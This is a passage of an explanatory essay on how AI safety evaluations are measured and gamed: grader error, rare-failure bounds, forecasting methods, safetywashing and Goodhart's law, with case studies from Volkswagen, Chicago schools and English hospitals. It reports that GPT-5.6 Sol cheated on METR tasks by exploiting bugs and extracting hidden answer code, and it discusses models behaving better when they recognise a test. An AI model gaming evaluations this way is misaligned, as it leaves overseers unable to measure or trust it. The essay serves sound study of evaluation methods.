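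Grading more answers does not correct a grader's bias. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper about models that process speech, compared an automated grader with human annotators on the same 500 answers. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 answers that the annotators considered safe, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. If it had the same error rates on a model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time, it would flag about 14.5% of answers, however many it graded.

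With the grader's sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, testers can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If the real false-alarm rate were 12.7% instead of 13.7%, the corrected estimate would rise from 1% to more than 2%. A check on 314 safe answers cannot measure the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, so people would have to review the flagged answers.

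### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

The result of METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on one scoring decision. METR gives models software tasks and compares their success with how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

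Sampling error in these estimates is large even without other problems. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had an additional problem because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

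| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the range the test can measure reliably |

Under the usual rule, the top of the interval is 8 times the bottom. Changing the rule multiplies the estimate by about 24. The same change only doubled METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.4.

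None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability, and counting it as success may overestimate it. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not regard any of the figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on evidence from the model's own developer.

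The time horizon measures capability, not safety, but safety arguments often depend on capability. A developer may argue that a model is too weak to do serious damage even if its safeguards fail. To support that argument, the developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and a test result that ranges from 11 hours to over 270 hours does not provide one.

### What a clean record allows

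Testers often see no failures at all. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, the solution is close to

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, a safeguard that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still fail 0.3% of the time. If people made a million such requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to establish that.

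Testers would need 30 million failure-free trials to bring the upper bound down to one failure in ten million conversations. Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem for aircraft control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average to see a single failure.

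Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by tracking how a program's failure rate fell as they fixed bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs. Each bug was rarer than the last, so finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), reached a similar conclusion about driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over 12 years to cover that distance. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes,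 so a major software update would, strictly speaking, reset the mileage count to zero.

Chatbots are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers could measure very low failure rates in a system that handles few inputs in real use but can process them quickly in a test. Running 30 million short conversations would be expensive but possible, though the developer would also have to grade them. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have to read 30,000 false alarms.

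The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, which is harder to achieve. Thirty million harmless chats provide almost no evidence about the biological safeguard, and nobody has a representative sample of what future attackers will type. Testing agents that work for hours is much more like testing Butler and Finelli's aircraft, because each trial takes so long.

### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

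Researchers have tried to estimate rare failures from much smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that a given request produces a harmful behaviour, which they call the request's *elicitation probability*. A request that the model refuses in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Testers can sometimes calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

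Jones and colleagues rank the test requests by elicitation probability, *p*, and study how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. Extreme value theory suggests that, for the riskiest requests, −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest request in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in requests, so the method predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest request in 1,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 10,000. A tester who had tried 100 requests and seen no failures could predict that wider use would turn up a request that causes a failure one time in ten.

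Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, but the forecast is much more informative than a report of no failures.

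The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- Real users send the same mix of requests as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if the mix changes.
- Attackers do not adapt. In practice, people who get a refusal change their approach.
- The trend continues beyond the data. The longest extrapolations covered a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas a popular model may handle a million times as many as a test.
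- The measured probability represents real harm. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, though a model can give the same information in many other words.

Angell and colleagues address the last assumption with *importance sampling*, which estimates the chance that a model gives any answer a grader considers harmful. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. If the original would give an answer once in ten million tries and the altered copy gives it once in ten, the answer counts as a millionth of a failure.

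This method matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But the main check used 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm the method's smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the developer helps. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models that give single replies without lengthy reasoning.

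The altered copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the copy usually gives harmful instructions bluntly, while the original's rare failures mostly occur in fictional stories. The samples might then contain no such stories, and the estimate would be far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage* and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the altered copy produces many failures.

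Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, not an altered copy, and sample more from half-written answers that seem more likely to end in harm. This still requires a good guess about which beginnings lead to harm. All of these methods also require knowing what people will ask.

### What testers can measure well today

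The most precise safety measurements are of common behaviours on a fixed set of questions, though precision does not make a test valid.

| Property | Noise today | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model gets facts wrong or refuses harmless requests, on a fixed set of questions | Low | Trials are cheap and most answers are easy to grade |
| Which of two versions refuses more of the same requests | Low | Paired comparison removes much of the variation |
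| Whether a known attack still works | Low | Testers can repeat it many times |
| How often answers to dangerous requests are harmful | Moderate to high | Results depend on the grader and the wording |
| What an agent can do on long tasks | High | There are few long tasks, and results depend on the set-up and on how testers count cheating |
| How much a model helps people in a laboratory | High | Trials are small and few people succeed |
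| How often rare, severe failures will occur in real use | Not measurable directly | Testers need millions of realistic trials or an untested extrapolation |
| Whether a safeguard will withstand new attacks | No meaningful error bar | Attackers search for weaknesses and do not act at random |

The last row is the hardest to address with statistics. Error bars describe how results would vary if testers drew more requests from the same source, but an attacker looks for one that works, such as a universal jailbreak. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that finding one failure does not reveal how probable failures are.

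For attacks, the effort that skilled testers put into breaking a safeguard is more informative than an error bar. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a developer can justifiably claim that its safeguard blocks at least 99.7% of requests like those in the test, but that figure doesn't apply to a trained biologist who has a month to try to get around it.

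## Why a measure gets worse once developers are judged by it

Testers could know exactly how often the model with the biological safeguard refuses the requests in their test and still be wrong about the safeguard if those requests did not ask for anything dangerous. Once a developer's sales or its permission to release a model depend on its score on such a test, the developer has a reason to raise the score in ways that do not improve safety.

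### What a score is evidence for

The same test score can be valid evidence for one claim and not for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *criterion*, which testers can measure directly, from a *construct*, an abstract quality they can only infer. A model's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is good evidence that it can answer textbook algebra questions, a criterion, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, a construct. Likewise, "the model refused 98% of these 1,000 requests" is a claim about a criterion, while "our safeguards stop dangerous biological help" is a claim about a construct.

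Salaudeen and colleagues divide validity into five forms, which raise different questions about the safeguard:

| Form of validity | General question | For the biological safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Do the requests cover every kind of help an attacker would need? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure or predict a real outcome? | Do people get less help from models that score better? |
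| Construct | Does the score capture the intended quality and nothing else? | Did the model refuse, or did it just not know the answer? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the model refuse as often when it works as an agent with tools? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Do developers neglect threats that the test leaves out? |

A test that does badly on some of these questions can still support a narrower claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a leading AI conference enforce a similar standard. Researchers who cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers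 would have to drop claims such as "safe enough to release".

### Comparing attack success rates

An *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Developers and researchers use it to rank both safeguards and attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these comparisons are often invalid. In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the researchers who ran it gave the new attack 392 tries at each request and judged the older one on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

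Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves by giving a Llama 2 model 160 requests, without any attack, and collecting 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, although with a different grader.

Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category clearly asked for something OpenAI's rules prohibit, so a model that answered the other nine had not necessarily failed.

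Graders can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. Testers can avoid this mistake by checking the grader's errors separately for each system.

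### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They combined each model's results on general tests, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score and measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Two popular measures of "alignment", MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly reflect which answers people prefer. They had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score, about as high as the average correlation between one capability test and another (67.5%).

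*Safetywashing* is presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. When a benchmark's scores rise with capability, a developer can do this without saying anything false, by training a larger model and reporting its higher "safety" score. Such a benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, but a higher score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety work.

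In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and got more mixed results. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. But the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, where more capable models did worse, so a developer could not pass off greater capability as safety on those tests.

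One question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

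Benchmarks for agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models tested.

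Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, came first of 18 models on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. A developer could therefore advertise the model as the safest on AgentHarm and leave out its R-Judge result.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A flawed test may still be useful while nobody has a reason to exploit its flaws. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned about using statistics to steer the economy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of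 AI agents, applies Goodhart's law to the gap between what people ask a system to do and what they want.

In an essay first published in 1976, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, when managers at an employment office rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

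Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his better examples, people in Chicago trusted the census more than election results, even though elections had elaborate protections against fraud and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

### The best of twenty

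*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever someone picks the highest score on an imperfect measure, even if nobody is dishonest.

Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of a safeguard, tests each one and releases the variant with the best score. Each score is

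score = true safety + noise

where true safety and noise are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.6.

True safety accounts for half the variance in scores, so the best estimate of a variant's true safety is half its score. The winner's true safety averages 1.3, and the other half of its score is luck. With 200 variants, the winner's score rises to about 3.9 and its true safety to about 1.9. The developer gets a safer system but overstates its safety by more. The same thing happens when a company tests many versions on a public leaderboard and reports the best.

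This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to correct. If the developer tests the winner again on new questions, its score will average 1.3. Retesting does not help if the source of the error stays the same, such as a grader that gives higher scores to the winner's style.

Large errors do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that Goodhart's law is weak when errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme differences in the quality being measured, higher scores among the top scorers can be associated with lower quality. If one of the 20 variants, chosen at random, exploits a flaw in the grader that adds 5 points to its score, it will win about nine times in ten, and the winner's true safety will average only about 0.2.

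### Extreme scores, false causes and deliberate gaming

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary systems breaks down at extreme scores. Among ordinary models, one that refuses a larger share of dangerous biology requests is probably safer. But a developer that pushes the refusal rate to 100% may end up with a model that refuses anything mentioning a virus, including a nurse's question about infection control. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

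In *causal* Goodhart, a score and the quality people want correlate only because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but choosing answers for their length will not make them more informative. In a safety test, careful training might lead models both to add warnings and to leave out dangerous details. If a grader rewards the warnings, a developer can train its model to add them without removing the dangerous details.

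*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately manipulates the measure. A developer that learns the test questions could train its model to refuse exactly those requests. The model might also behave better when it recognises a test. In 2022, *Scaling Laws* described its models as too weak for such strategies but said later ones might be capable of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in METR's tests, suggests that this concern was justified.

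### When only some of the work counts

Developers can also make a score misleading by working honestly on what it measures. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for test results, teachers lose money by spending time on pupils' curiosity. A strong reward for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure one task well.

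A simple version of their model shows what this implies for a safety score. Let *m* be the developer's work on what the score measures, such as refusing familiar kinds of request. Let *u* be its work on what the score leaves out, such as resisting new attacks. The developer gains 3 from each unit of either kind of work, because it wants to avoid accidents, and an extra reward *b* from each unit of *m*. The work costs it (*m*² + *u*² + *mu*)/2, where the *mu* term reflects competition for the same staff. The developer does best when

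*m* + *u*/2 = 3 + *b* and *u* + *m*/2 = 3

which gives *m* = 2 + 4*b*/3 and *u* = 2 − 2*b*/3. The effect on safety depends on how the two kinds of work combine:

| Reward *b* | Measured work *m* | Unmeasured work *u* | Safety if each needs the other (*m* × *u*) | Safety if they simply add up (*m* + *u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
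| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If each kind of work needs the other, a small reward improves safety, but a reward above 1.5 makes it worse than no reward, even though the score keeps rising as the reward grows. If the benefits of the two kinds of work add up, a larger reward is always better. Protection against attackers is closer to the first case, because an attacker who finds an unguarded route can ignore the guarded ones. Everyday faults are closer to the second, since fewer false medical answers are an improvement even if the model is still rude.

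Customers can discourage developers from neglecting some of the work that a measure leaves out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 24 of 40 agent benchmarks as measuring only safety. An agent that did nothing might score well on such a test, but nobody would buy it. Customers are much less likely to notice if a developer neglects protection against new biological attacks.

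The stakes attached to a score should therefore depend on how much of the important work it covers. If regulators, insurers and large customers all rely on one narrow test, their combined rewards could raise *b* past the point where it helps. A bad result on such a test is a good reason for closer inspection, but a good result should not be enough to approve a model's release.

### When a gamed measure is better than none

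Defenders of imperfect scores can reply that people would otherwise have to choose by reputation, advertising or guesswork. The best-of-twenty example supports this reply. Picking a variant at random gives an average true safety of 0, and picking the truly safest gives 1.87. Picking by the noisy score gives 1.3, about 70% of the possible gain, even though half the winner's lead is luck.

A gamed measure is better than none if people make better decisions with it than without it. If they use it to choose between systems, safer systems must still tend to score higher after developers have adapted to the test. If the flaw worth 5 points mainly helped unsafe variants, choosing by score could be worse than choosing at random. If they use it to reward developers, the extra work on what the test measures must add more safety than is lost by doing less of the work it doesn't measure.

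The comparison also depends on what people would do without the score. A customer who will buy some AI system anyway benefits from even a weak guide to which is safer. But a regulator would have done better with no score if a gamed one led it to allow the release of a dangerous model it would otherwise have delayed.

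## How measures were gamed in car testing, schools and hospitals

Carmakers, schools and hospitals have faced high-stakes scores for decades, so researchers have had time to compare those scores with cars' performance on the road, students' results on retests and patients' own accounts. They found gaming that ranged from tape over a car's seams to illegal software. One measure, the independent crash test, remained fairly reliable.

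### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. A carmaker must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a model meets the legal limit for these gases before selling it in the United States, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The evidence came from a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen could not sell a model that failed, and it was advertising its diesels to Americans as clean and economical.

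Volkswagen wrote software that recognised emissions tests. According to the EPA's formal accusation in 2015, it tracked the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering helped reveal a test because a car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel. When the readings matched the test, the software switched the emission controls fully on; otherwise, it cut them back. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, the larger engines emitted up to nine times the limit and the smaller ones up to 40 times, or 10 to 40 times according to Yacobucci (2015), a briefing for the US Congress.

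Outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. A team at West Virginia University, working with a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the Volkswagen results on diesel engines in general or on instruments that read too high.

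These 2014 findings led regulators to investigate, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. A week after accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for software that cheats emissions tests. The extra testing led the agency to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of failing to disclose software that affected emissions in about 104,000 diesels.

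The European Union made road tests part of the approval of new car models from September 2017. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise and partly to give carmakers time to adapt. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from those approved just before it. This is good evidence of real improvement, because a carmaker cannot easily prepare for a sensor it doesn't know about. But the road test excludes extreme temperatures and very hard driving, and many older diesels are still in use.

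### Fuel economy without outright fraud

Europe's official fuel-consumption figures also came from a laboratory test on rollers. Little depended on them until 2007, when the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, as measured by the same test. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began taxing cars by their official emissions.

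*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers could improve their test figures without breaking the rules. They could submit a car without its optional equipment, remove the side mirrors, tape over the seams, overinflate the tyres, and tune the engine to the exact speeds and accelerations in the test. Outside facilities ran the tests, but the carmakers funded them.

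Reynaert and Sallee measured the effect using records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which covered about 266,000 drivers who entered their mileage each time they filled up. The average official fuel consumption of new models fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014. On the road, it fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. The gap between road and test figures grew from around 12% for models released in the late 1990s to almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent gains since the policy began were false.

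Changes in traffic or in the mix of cars don't explain the trend. After various adjustments for such factors, the gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points, and it grew for every major carmaker. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other drivers. That would affect the size of the gap in any one year, but it would explain the growth only if company drivers had become steadily more wasteful relative to other drivers.

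Buyers probably gained from the gaming. To meet the limit honestly, carmakers would have had to steer people towards smaller or more expensive cars than they wanted. Gaming let carmakers avoid much of this and charge less. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the lower prices were worth more to buyers than what they lost by choosing a car using a false fuel figure. The published version, Reynaert and Sallee (2021), reaches the same conclusion. This holds only where a regulation is raising prices. Without one, a carmaker that exaggerates fuel economy can charge more for it, so buyers pay more and still choose a car using a false figure.

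Gaming the emissions tests mainly harmed people affected by climate change, so customers had little reason to punish it. At $40 per tonne of carbon, the missing emissions reductions were worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Honest carmakers were also at a disadvantage, because the policy roughly tripled what a single company could gain by gaming the tests while its rivals complied.

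The European Union brought in a more realistic laboratory test from 2017 and later required new cars to record their own fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel on the road than in the new test, and diesels about 18% more. These figures are not strictly comparable with the Dutch ones, but the test seems to have improved. Plug-in hybrids are the exception. Their emissions were about three and a half times the official figure, which was based on the assumption that people would charge them far more often than they do.

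### Teachers who changed the answers

Each spring, Chicago's public schools gave pupils a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. Until 1996, parents and teachers mostly used the results to see how a child was doing. Then the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading. It could ultimately close these schools and reassign or dismiss their staff. From 1997 it also made pupils in certain grades repeat the year if they scored too low.

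Some teachers and administrators cheated by changing answers, telling pupils what to write or getting hold of the questions early. They had the opportunity to change answers because staff kept the completed answer sheets for several days and were supposed to tidy up stray pencil marks. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating in the answers of every pupil who took the test from 1993 to 2000.

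The first sign was a jump in a class's scores that disappeared a year later, since pupils do not keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against others in the same grade and subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

*g*² + (1 − *h*)²

where *g* is the rank of this year's gain and *h* is the rank of the same pupils' gain the following year. A class in the middle both times scores 0.5. One that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

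The second sign was a strange pattern of answers. They combined four measures:

- many pupils giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- answers that are very similar on a few questions and ordinary on the rest
- pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right

Strange answers and sudden jumps and falls in scores can each occur by chance, and in most classes the two were largely unrelated. But in the classes with the strangest answers, sudden jumps and falls were far more common than the pattern in ordinary classes predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that it occurred in 4–5% of classes a year.

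Jacob and Levitt's estimate of teacher cheating is a minimum, because their method often misses moderate cheating. When they simulated cheating by changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught it only 4% of the time. Changing six answers for half the class raised the detection rate to just under 60%. The method wrongly flagged simulated good teachers who produced gains of the same size only 2% of the time.

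In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited them to choose about 120 classes for a retest, which Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test a few weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under close guard. The reading results, in points gained since spring 2001, were:

| Type of class | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
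|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and a large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Pupils may have tried less hard on a retest, but results from the random classes suggest that this lowered scores by only about 2 points. Scores in the most suspicious classes fell by 16 points. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains, so the method could also clear good teachers of suspicion.

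Cheating rose with the stakes. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* reports that the two policies increased it by about 29% and 43% in weak classes, but had no significant effect in strong classes, which had little to fear. The threat of sanctions was enough to cause this, since the city did not carry out its final sanction against any elementary school in those years. Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was 65% less common in classes that combined several grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests. It was about 50% more common where teachers tested their own pupils, although only third-grade teachers did this, so something else about that grade may explain part of the difference.

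Chicago investigated 29 classes after the retests and disciplined a number of teachers and principals. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case of discipline in a decade. A preliminary analysis suggested that cheating fell in 2003, but it could not rule out that some teachers had just become more careful. Even without cheating, the scores would not have been fully trustworthy. Much of the honest improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same skills, probably because teachers had taught to this one.

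### English hospital waiting times

In the early 2000s the English health service set targets for how long patients waited. Emergency departments had to admit, treat or discharge patients within four hours, and ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Other targets limited the wait for planned operations. The results counted towards a public rating of zero to three stars for each *trust*, a local organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes these ratings, which the government published from 2001 to 2005. Managers of failing trusts risked losing their jobs.

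Reported performance improved. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned operation. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22% respectively.

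Some trusts met their targets partly by gaming them. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a spike in calls with a response time of exactly eight minutes. A fixed threshold makes this tempting, because a trust that reaches 74% of emergencies in time needs to reclassify only one call in a hundred to pass. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times. Emergency patients also had to get a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met this requirement by putting trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds.

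The worst harm came from neglecting work that the targets didn't cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Investigators found such cases through spot checks, special inquiries and complaints, because nobody systematically audited the figures. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they were seen that quickly. The 19-point gap is too large to ignore, but it does not measure fraud, because some patients may have misremembered or started counting earlier than the hospital did.

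Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement was real. *Space, place and (waiting) time* argues that hospitals treated few additional patients and met targets for planned care by treating those who had waited longest before more urgent patients. The evidence for emergency care is more favourable. *New Zealand's emergency department target* cites several researchers who credit the English target with real gains in speed and quality, because the same improvement did not occur in Scotland and Wales. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated that the four-hour target reduced deaths by about 14% among the patients it affected. Survival rates are much harder to fake than waiting times, so this is strong evidence that some of the improvement was real.

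The government dropped the star ratings after 2005 but kept the four-hour target. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the government lowered the required share from 98% to 95% in 2010 and made the target one of several indicators in 2011. These changes reduced the pressure to game the figures, but the system still had no regular independent audit.

### Crash tests that change

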